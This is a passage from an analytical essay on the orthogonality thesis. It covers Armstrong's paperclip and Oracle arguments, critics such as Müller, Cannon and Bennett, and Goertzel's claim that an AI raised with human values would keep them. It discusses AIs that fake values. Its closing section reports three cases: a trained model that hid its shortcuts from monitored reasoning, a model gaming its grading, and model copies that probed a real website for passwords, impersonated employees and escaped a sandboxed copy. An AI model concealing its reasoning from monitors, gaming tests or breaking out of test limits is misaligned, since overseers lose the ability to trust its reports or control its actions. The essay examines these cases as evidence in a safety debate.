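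These examples show that a person can be very clever without being good, but they don't show that anyone has had a final goal as strange as making paperclips. Armstrong therefore suggests ways to build an intelligent agent with such a goal. Designers might copy a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is speculative. They could also use threats, since someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything. The AI would contain a simple program that checks progress towards the goal and punishes the rest of the system if there is none. The rest might care only about its own survival, but the AI as a whole would pursue the goal.

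It is debatable whether the goal is a final goal for that AI, because the part that does the thinking pursues it only as a means. It counts as final under Armstrong's behavioural definition. A moral realist who cares about what a mind values for its own sake may be unimpressed, but the AI would be just as dangerous to people in its way.

### Superintelligences that people could build

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligences that people could build, because the process that produces them, such as directed evolution or an AI repeatedly improving itself, might never lead to certain goals. He distinguishes two ways this might happen. Under incompleteness, no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Under convergence, every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals, meaning a set smaller than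 the present range of human motivations.

Either incompleteness or convergence would contradict the orthogonality thesis, but incompleteness would give little support to the hope that a superintelligence would be benevolent. A superintelligence might be unable to have poetry or gardening as a goal but still be able to have making paperclips as one. The hope requires superintelligences to converge on a few goals, and those goals must be good.

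Convergence requires a good deal. For the vast majority of goals, it must be true that

1. a superintelligence with that goal is possible;
2. someone who has the goal could build a superintelligence;
3. every attempt to give the superintelligence that goal would nevertheless fail, because it would end up with one of the favoured goals instead;
4. this would happen even if the builders foresaw the drift and did everything they could to prevent it;
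5. an agent that made itself more intelligent, step by step, could not keep the goal either.

The fourth condition is the hardest to believe. Builders who wanted something immoral would program their AI not to care about morality and do everything they could to stop its goals from changing. Armstrong therefore thinks convergence is very unlikely. He says the same argument counts less strongly against incompleteness, because it is more plausible that a few types of goal are out of reach than that nearly all of them are.

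Everyone who tries to square the circle will fail, however determined they are, and a proof shows why. Kornai has no such proof for ethics. Without one, or at least a description of what would stop every builder, there is little reason to expect them all to fail.

Ordinary failure is much easier to imagine, because programmers often get something other than what they wanted. Armstrong points out that this does not support convergence, since accidents and faulty work should make the resulting goals more varied than the intended ones. He also thinks convergence sounds plausible mainly because of the words people use. It seems reasonable to say that all rational beings would adopt the same morality, but ridiculous to say that all super-efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started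 feeding the hungry.

### The Oracle argument

An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including questions about what would happen if someone did a certain thing. Armstrong argues that if people could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. Suppose the human-level AI controls a shipment of steel and asks the Oracle about three ways to use it. The Oracle gives these (invented) predictions:

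| Action | Paperclips made | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the steel into paperclips | 500 million | 0 |
| Turn the steel into hospital equipment | 0 | 2,000 |
| Use half the steel for each | 250 million | 1,200 |

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will choose the first action. If someone replaces it with an AI that wants to save as many lives as possible, the new AI will choose the second, even though the Oracle's predictions are the same.

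Armstrong says that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must therefore hold that nobody can build an Oracle. This would be odd, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions to choose between them. One would have to believe that a machine can predict consequences only if it has certain goals, and would lose this ability if its goals changed.

A realist could reply that an Oracle intelligent enough to discover the moral truth would refuse to help the paperclip maker, or would lie to it. That is possible, but such a machine would not be an Oracle in Armstrong's sense, so the realist would still have to explain why nobody could build one that simply answered. A more practical difficulty is that the human-level AI can only ask about actions it has thought of, and a superintelligence would think of better ones. The human-level AI could ask the Oracle to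 suggest the action that leads to the most paperclips. The Oracle would then be planning as well as predicting, for a goal it does not share, and opponents may doubt that it would do so. Armstrong thinks they would have to deny that anyone can build a general-purpose planner.

He adds that people might have a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence. They might also bribe a benevolent AI to serve another goal for a day, then switch it off and start a fresh copy, or give an AI goals inside a game and trade favours there for advice about the real world. He concedes that the committee would fail against a fantastically superhuman AI, and that the other tricks may not always work. But someone who denies the thesis has to say that no trick would ever work.

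### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

Armstrong may seem to win the argument by definition, since he defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals. One of the online criticisms he cites, the philosopher John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), accuses Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game" in his answer to the case of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Danaher thinks that if the man's indifference is unsustainable, this is because anyone good at planning would be unable to keep it up. He also asks why only low intelligence should limit the goals an agent can have. If a very stupid agent can't have a very complicated goal, perhaps a very intelligent one can't have a trivial one.

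Danaher's question is a good one, but it shows that the definition does not settle the matter. Only benevolent agents might have been highly effective at achieving their goals, and Armstrong needs AIXI, the range of human goals and the Oracle to argue otherwise. The definition only rules out the reply that a machine with bad goals would not be truly intelligent. Pearce replies this way when he denies that a mind blind to experience is fully intelligent. Waser, in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, goes further. He proposes that intelligence should include the desire to live and work with others to improve life for all, and says that there would then be no risk to humanity. But a machine without this desire would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent.

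Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a subtler objection. The usual argument for AI risk has two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which they say includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. So the premises do not form a valid argument.

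Müller and Cannon illustrate this with their Go-playing superintelligence. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To realise this, it has to think about its wider situation as well as the board. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do that would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so it seems arbitrary to say that a machine more intelligent than humans would not.

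Häggström replies that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that would not serve some goal. He also finds it ambiguous to say that certain thoughts are not accessible to the machine, because it can consider any thought a human can but will not accept one it judges to be false. For example, a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the machine will correctly reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

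Häggström recognises that a moral realist will not accept this meaning of "better", and that his own reply fails if all three conditions of his Tall Order hold. Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation, and wonder whether a superintelligence with no motivation is possible, or would be dangerous. But the Go machine would have plenty of motivation to win at Go.

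Their objection is weaker against Armstrong, because he doesn't imagine a superintelligence that is unable to think about its goals. He expects a human-level AI to debate the role of religion in politics at least as well as an average person, and a superhuman one to write the most successful novels and do the best research. He argues that even this intelligence, which is general by most standards, could serve almost any goal. Humans sometimes revise their goals, so a general intelligence can do so, but this doesn't show that every such mind would, or that they would all revise them in the same direction.

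### Whether intelligence depends on a body

Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, attacks Armstrong's favourite example, AIXI. AIXI favours shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and that depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) AIXI uses. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can behave arbitrarily badly. Jan Leike and Hutter, AIXI's inventor, had already given examples in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). In one, AIXI sticks to a fixed way of behaving as long as its expected future reward stays well above zero, so it never explores enough to find anything better. They also show that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard mathematical measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different universal machine from AIXI's.

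Bennett regards the universal machine as a kind of body. He argues that every agent's performance depends on its body, and that every body suits some goals better than others. He concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent, and that people think otherwise only because they treat software as separate from hardware, much as Descartes separated the mind from the body. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly connects intelligence and goals, on the grounds that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

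Bennett's objection damages Armstrong's claim that AIXI is the best possible agent for any reward. But Armstrong needs only some highly effective agent for each goal, and it can be a different agent for each one. Bennett himself says that any way of behaving can be optimal in the right body. If so, someone who wanted an effective paperclip maximiser could look for a body suited to making paperclips. Bennett gives no reason to think that bodies in general favour benevolence.

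### What a moral realist can still believe

Armstrong's arguments do not affect the premises that there are moral truths and that acting on them would be good for humans. A moral realist could accept his whole paper and still believe that building a paperclip maximiser would be very wrong.

Armstrong's conclusion conflicts with the convergence claim. If he is right, at least one of realism, knowability and strong internalism is false, but he does not say which. AIXI could predict every word a moral philosopher will ever write and still pursue whatever earns its reward. A realist could give up internalism, or keep it and say that a machine unmoved by the moral truth does not really know it.

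A realist who is confident of all three premises could instead conclude that Armstrong's machines are impossible. She would need to be more confident of strong internalism than of the claim that determined people could build an Oracle. This seems hard to defend, because few philosophers accept internalism in the form she needs.

### Possible and likely

Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, people may never build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people confuse the orthogonality thesis with the much stronger claim that there is almost no relationship between intelligence and goals. If the stronger claim were true, and only a tiny proportion of goals were compatible with human survival, an AI would almost certainly be hostile. The post attributes the confusion partly to Armstrong's phrase "extremely little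 constraint", which might mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but which readers may take to mean that all combinations are about equally likely. In a small poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship or an extremely weak one, though in a differently worded poll 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible in theory.

According to the post, Armstrong also argues against too strong a claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would share a few goals. Someone might think only that most of them would be benevolent. Nearly all developers, for instance, want an AI that is compatible with human life, and such an AI may not be much harder to build than any other kind. One commenter on the post observed that cars could in principle have any goals, but that this tells us almost nothing about the goals they will have.

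The complaint is fair about probabilities. Armstrong's paper does little to challenge someone who claims only that a superintelligence will probably be good. But a single possible counterexample would refute the claim that intelligence by itself guarantees benevolence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis in this limited way, stating that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. Other commenters on the 2022 post agreed that the thesis does not show that AI is likely to be dangerous. They said the case for worrying rests on further arguments, such as that agents with very different final goals would all find power useful.

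Arguments about which goals a superintelligence is likely to have don't necessarily favour humans either. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, grants that a mind could have almost any goal, but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals lead them to keep increasing their own intelligence. On this view, superintelligences would tend to converge on similar goals, but these would be neither making paperclips nor following human morality.

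Armstrong makes no claim about which goals are likely. He expects a specific team to build the first AIs and aim for a narrow range of goals, perhaps by training the AI through contact with certain people or by teaching it ethical principles. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to such a team that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals, and that they will have to work carefully to instil the goals they value.

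## Ben Goertzel: an AI raised with human values would keep developing as humans do

Armstrong warned that anyone building a superintelligence would have to work carefully to give it good goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was already trying to build artificial general intelligence in 2000, thinks a good upbringing could do much to give an AI such goals. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he proposes two theses. The Value Learning Thesis is roughly that an AI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it those values through experience as it grows up. The Value Evolution Thesis is that if such an AI then keeps improving itself, it will end up with roughly the same values as humans who enhance their own minds. He says both are far from proven, but finds them more solid than the orthogonality thesis and more relevant to the AI that people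 will actually build.

Neither thesis needs moral realism. Goertzel's AI would have human values because humans taught it, whether or not those values were true. He doubts that anyone can identify a fixed core of human values. A century or two ago, most people would have included faith in God in that core, and "family values" may mean little in a future where people have cured death and engineer their children. He also makes no claim about minds in general, so a paperclip maximiser that nobody raised with human values is not a counterexample to either thesis.

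### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

Goertzel started from *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), in which Richard Loosemore attacks a familiar story about AI. Programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds the story inconsistent because the machine is clever enough that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that kindness to people might mean forcing on them something they violently oppose.

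The programmers would presumably tell the machine that its plan resulted from a design error. The story requires the machine to reply that it doesn't care, and Loosemore thinks it could do this only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. He expects it to notice this contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context, as human minds do. He points out that about seven billion minds already work this way, and that there is no working example of a rigidly logical one.

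Loosemore developed this argument in a Facebook discussion, which Goertzel reproduced in a 2015 post on the website of IEET, an institute for ethics and emerging technologies. In his example, someone asks an AI to put a red block on a green block, and it writes a sonnet instead, while admitting that sonnets have nothing to do with blocks. Nobody would think it intelligent. He argues that an AI that went ahead with the drip, knowing it conflicted with everything people mean by happiness, would have been making mistakes like this all along.

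This is a good argument against the fear of an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but a weaker one against the fear of an AI that understands them and has a different goal. Kaj Sotala, who had earlier helped make the case for worrying about AI, discussed Loosemore's paper in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). A commenter there named Vadim imagined an AI that had learned to maximise dopamine. If asked whether dopamine drips were a good idea, it would say no, because it would correctly predict that this answer would give the questioner more dopamine. It could admit that it was fallible and that its programmers had meant something different, and still pursue dopamine, since neither fact changes how much a drip delivers.

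Sotala agrees with Loosemore that the drip story is very unlikely as told. He argues only that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts, so an otherwise intelligent AI might end up with different values.

### The Value Learning Thesis

Goertzel admits that he doesn't fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, but he shares the intuition that an AI that behaves as if it has certain values in many contexts probably does have them. He looked for a version that he could justify more easily. His thesis concerns an AI that meets these conditions:

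1. Its general intelligence rises over time from below the human level to the human level.
2. People teach it some variety of human values, with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, and do so through its own dealings with humans in real situations as well as in the abstract.
3. It generally has little computing power beyond the minimum that a system of its design needs to do what its teachers ask.

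Goertzel thinks that once an AI raised with human values reaches the human level, it will very likely act, and judge what humans do, basically in line with those values. He says this applies to both children and most realistic AIs.

His reason is that having human values is easier than faking them. Yudkowsky often points out that human values are complex, and concludes that an arbitrarily chosen intelligence would be unlikely to respect them. Goertzel accepts this, but argues that the same complexity makes human values hard to fake. A web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain, and people who live in a foreign culture very often end up sincerely adopting it. On his account, mirror neurons also let the brain model other people using some of the machinery it uses to be itself, which saves effort and works best when the people share values. He allows that the thesis may hold more for some AI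 designs than for others.

As he words it, the thesis is only about behaviour, so an AI that faked human values perfectly would satisfy it. He clearly wants more than that, because his next thesis, the Value Evolution Thesis, assumes an AI that would be very unlikely to abandon human values even if it would lose nothing by doing so.

### Whether having values is easier than faking them

An AI that holds human values and one that fakes them both need to understand what humans value. The faker also needs a goal of its own and has to keep working out when to hide it, so Goertzel is right that faking takes more work. But it may not take much more, because most of the complexity lies in human values and a goal like making paperclips adds little.

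An AI might also go wrong by sincerely adopting values that agree with human ones in every situation it met while growing up but disagree elsewhere. Vadim compared this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who reproduced and so led to people who want sex and invent condoms. Such an AI would have no lies to keep track of, so Goertzel's argument about the effort of lying would not apply to it.

Sotala replied that few people learn as children that dopamine drips are wrong, yet most reject them as soon as they hear of them. Learning ordinary cases seems to teach people enough of the structure behind them to deal with strange ones. But an AI might find a different structure in the same cases, perhaps because humans have information that it lacks. Sotala once spoke with someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who had believed, until a rather late age, that people cried only to get sympathy.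 This person had nevertheless been socially successful, even charismatic.

Sotala also suspects that many people behave well partly because others hold them to account. An AI that learned from them might learn to behave well only while someone could punish it. Values may also depend on bodily needs. A commenter on Goertzel's post pointed out that an AI might come to value cows' lives as highly as human lives much sooner than people will, because it doesn't eat. Sotala concludes that the problem is hard, but that bright, cautious people who take it seriously will probably solve it.

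Goertzel's argument is least helpful when computing power is plentiful, because scarcity is what makes it hard for an AI to fake human values. With computing power to spare, an AI could work out what its teachers wanted to see while pursuing something else. Goertzel could answer that by the time an AI has that much computing power, it will already have human values and will want to keep them. But its developers would then have to limit its computing power throughout its upbringing, even though more would usually make it more useful.

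Vadim asked how anyone would know how much an AI could do with a given amount of computing power, especially if it rewrote itself. Someone, evidently Goertzel, replied that the designers of OpenCog, the AI system he was then developing, knew how each algorithm's ability grew with computing power. Researchers could also inspect an AI that was still below the human level, copy it, and alter the copies to see how their behaviour changed. He thought this would probably, though not certainly, rule out the worst faking. Vadim answered that this would be like studying other animals' brains to get a sense of what a brain of a given size can do, then relying on that to predict the effects of *Homo sapiens*.

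### The Value Evolution Thesis

Suppose the AI has reached the human level with genuine human values and now improves itself step by step. It studies each change before making it and undoes any that soon prove obviously bad. Goertzel compares it with a population of humans who have roughly the same values and upgrade their own brains. They are open with other people about what they are doing, and they let close peers reverse any change that goes against their shared values. The Value Evolution Thesis is that the probability distribution over the minds that might eventually result will be very similar in both cases.

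Goertzel adds the condition that the shared values include a belief in substrate independence, the view that a mind's pattern of organisation matters most and the material it runs on matters much less. Someone with this view can regard a digital copy of a person as the same person. An AI and humans who all held it would consider themselves basically the same, and since they would also share values, Goertzel expects them to change themselves in basically the same ways.

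The belief also has to be roughly true. If brains and computers work very differently, the AI and the humans would probably develop differently whatever they believed. Pearce thinks it matters enormously what a mind is made of, since he denies that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious. Goertzel's definition allows for a brain that relies on quantum effects, but he says a practical machine with a mind like ours would then need to be a quantum computer. So if Pearce is right, the thesis probably fails for the AIs people are building now.

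Goertzel also considers the worry that development might be chaotic, so that small initial differences between the AI and humans would become enormous. He doubts that the difference between a human and an AI with similar values would matter much more than the difference between two humans with moderately different values. If chaos made the AI diverge from humans, it would make humans diverge from one another too. The distributions of human and AI outcomes would then both be very spread out, but they could still resemble each other.

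The two distributions could match, but they could also both be very spread out and still cover mostly different minds. They would match only if the difference between humans and the AI mattered no more than the differences among humans, and the worry is that it matters more. Humans all have bodies, childhoods and a need for food, so they may share a good deal that an AI would lack.

Goertzel's comparison is also uneven in that his humans let other people reverse their changes, whereas his AI reverses its own. If a change damaged the AI's judgement, the AI might no longer see that the change was a mistake.

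### Whether that future would be benevolent

Goertzel expects the AI's eventual values to differ radically from current human values, but this doesn't worry him because he expects human values to change radically too. Each generation may find the next one acceptable, but small changes add up, and distant descendants may seem bizarre or outrageous to their ancestors. Modern people have probably given up many values that cavemen considered essential. If the AI's future resembles the one humans would reach, he considers that an unusual kind of "human-friendliness", and the only kind we can sensibly ask for.

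Goertzel's thesis is reasonable as a claim about the distant future, since few people would want to fix today's values for ever. But it only compares the AI's future with that of humans who enhanced themselves. If those humans would end up cruel, an AI that ended up equally cruel would confirm the thesis. In the 2016 paper, Goertzel expects a future that is generally desirable in a human sense, which also requires the human path to be a good one.

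The comparison also leaves out what happens to people during the change. If humanity took a thousand years to reach some new set of values, people would change together, and those who disliked the direction could argue about it. An AI might reach those values much faster, while ordinary humans still had their old ones. It might then regard them roughly as we regard cavemen, and Goertzel's thesis doesn't cover how it would treat them.

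In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), Goertzel applies his theses to OpenCog and finds that it would support only "a limited version" of the Value Learning Thesis. Because OpenCog reasons with probabilities, it would tend to remove inconsistencies from the values it learned. For example, people care far more about feeding a starving child in front of them than one on the other side of the world, and he would not expect the AI to share this bias. He expects it to favor modern values over "archaic" ones such as loyalty to one's tribe. He acknowledges that the resulting values are essentially his own, and that people who prefer the archaic ones would be less happy with them.

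In the same year Goertzel made a much bolder suggestion, which is easy to confuse with the two theses. He suspects that nearly all superintelligences will in some sense converge on a "universal value system" centred on a few values such as Joy, Growth and Choice. In his plans for OpenCog, these mean the pleasure of sentient beings, the creation of new patterns, and sentient beings' ability to choose, throughout the universe. This is a form of the convergence claim, and it would apply even to minds that nobody had raised with human values. Goertzel offers it as an intuition and says that his two theses do not depend on it.

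Even if this were true, it would not be very reassuring, because Goertzel says these universal values are so abstract that they probably include many specific value systems we would find abhorrent. For example, a superintelligence might create more joy and more new patterns by replacing humans with something else. Goertzel also lists Joy, Growth and Choice among the goals that programmers should give OpenCog, rather than leaving it to find them for itself.

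### From 2012 to 2025

Goertzel had debated these questions with Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the institute where Yudkowsky works, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). He said the orthogonality thesis might be true in principle, but doubted that this mattered. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which says that in the real world different levels of intelligence will be highly correlated with different ranges of final goals. He thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to have a stupid goal, such as filling the cosmos with Mickey Mice or calculating the digits of pi. If someone tried to build one that cared only about pi, he thought it would probably end up with a less idiotic goal. A reader objected that some humans happily spend their lives working on pi.

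Muehlhauser asked why a system would decide that its goal was stupid and change it, when keeping the goal would make the system more likely to achieve it. Goertzel answered that a superintelligence might not be optimising anything. He thought that calling it an optimiser was like a dog regarding a human as an "eating and mating power". He may be right, but this doesn't explain why the system's goals would get better. Goertzel had a strong intuition that OpenCog would be benevolent if people raised it properly, but said he could fully argue only that it might be.

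In his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel still granted that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have arbitrarily stupid values, but he argued more fully that this was unlikely in practice. He wrote that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals. He also argued that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random.

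The comparison with animals is weak evidence, because mammals care for their young and many live in groups. Their compassion may come from this history, which an AI would not share. The point about mind children is better because it concerns what developers are likely to do, but it depends on their methods working.

Goertzel now also puts more weight on who controls AI and how they use it. He wants many people to own and govern it, and he wants it to learn from work in education, health care and science. In 2012 he mostly argued that intelligence and stupid goals don't go together, but by 2025 he mostly described conditions that people would have to create. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AI, and in 2025 he said that nothing can guarantee a good outcome.

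### Evidence from current models

In his 2025 essay, Goertzel also cites the large language models behind chatbots. Training can meaningfully influence how they behave, which he takes as a hint that AIs can learn values. That influence is at least evidence that they can learn to display values. But if training can give a model good values, it can presumably give it bad ones too, so this isn't evidence that intelligence makes good values more likely.

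In October 2026, Google reported a case that bears on whether displaying values is harder than having them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without properly doing it, accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model wrote down while it worked. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

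*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page on LessWrong, quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

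This is awkward for Goertzel, because it was easier for the model to stop mentioning shortcuts than to stop taking them, and leaving something out doesn't require an elaborate web of lies. He could reply that the teaching was inconsistent, since the model could still earn rewards by taking shortcuts but was penalized for mentioning them. That seems right, but teachers who can judge only what they see may often make this mistake without noticing. The model also still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the concealment was far from complete.

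Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google did release, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. This is mildly encouraging, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), the research company Trajectory Labs ran another experiment on the same model. It told about 40 copies never to stop or give up, and asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. The AIs began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, for passwords and records. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline so they could write to its staff. The AIs sent 487 messages in three hours, some impersonating real employees. The researchers then moved the test to a local copy of the website, but some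 of the AIs realised it was a copy and found their way back to the real one.

However honest the model normally is, it acted dishonestly when it was given an impossible task and ordered to persist. Its usual honesty may still be real, since people under pressure also do things that they sincerely think are wrong, and the order may have led the model to put obedience first. But Goertzel's argument depends on values that last when an AI has both the motive and the opportunity to abandon them, and this model's honesty quickly failed.

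Neither finding refutes the Value Learning Thesis, because language models don't clearly meet its conditions. They learn largely from text, with less of the shared activity Goertzel has in mind, and developers often give them extra computing power to improve their answers. He also thinks they lack the architecture needed for human-level intelligence, and he is building a different kind of system. Still, it would be inconsistent for him to count language models as evidence only when training improves their behaviour. And if the companies with the most capable AIs don't raise them as he describes, his thesis gives no reassurance about those AIs, even if it is true.
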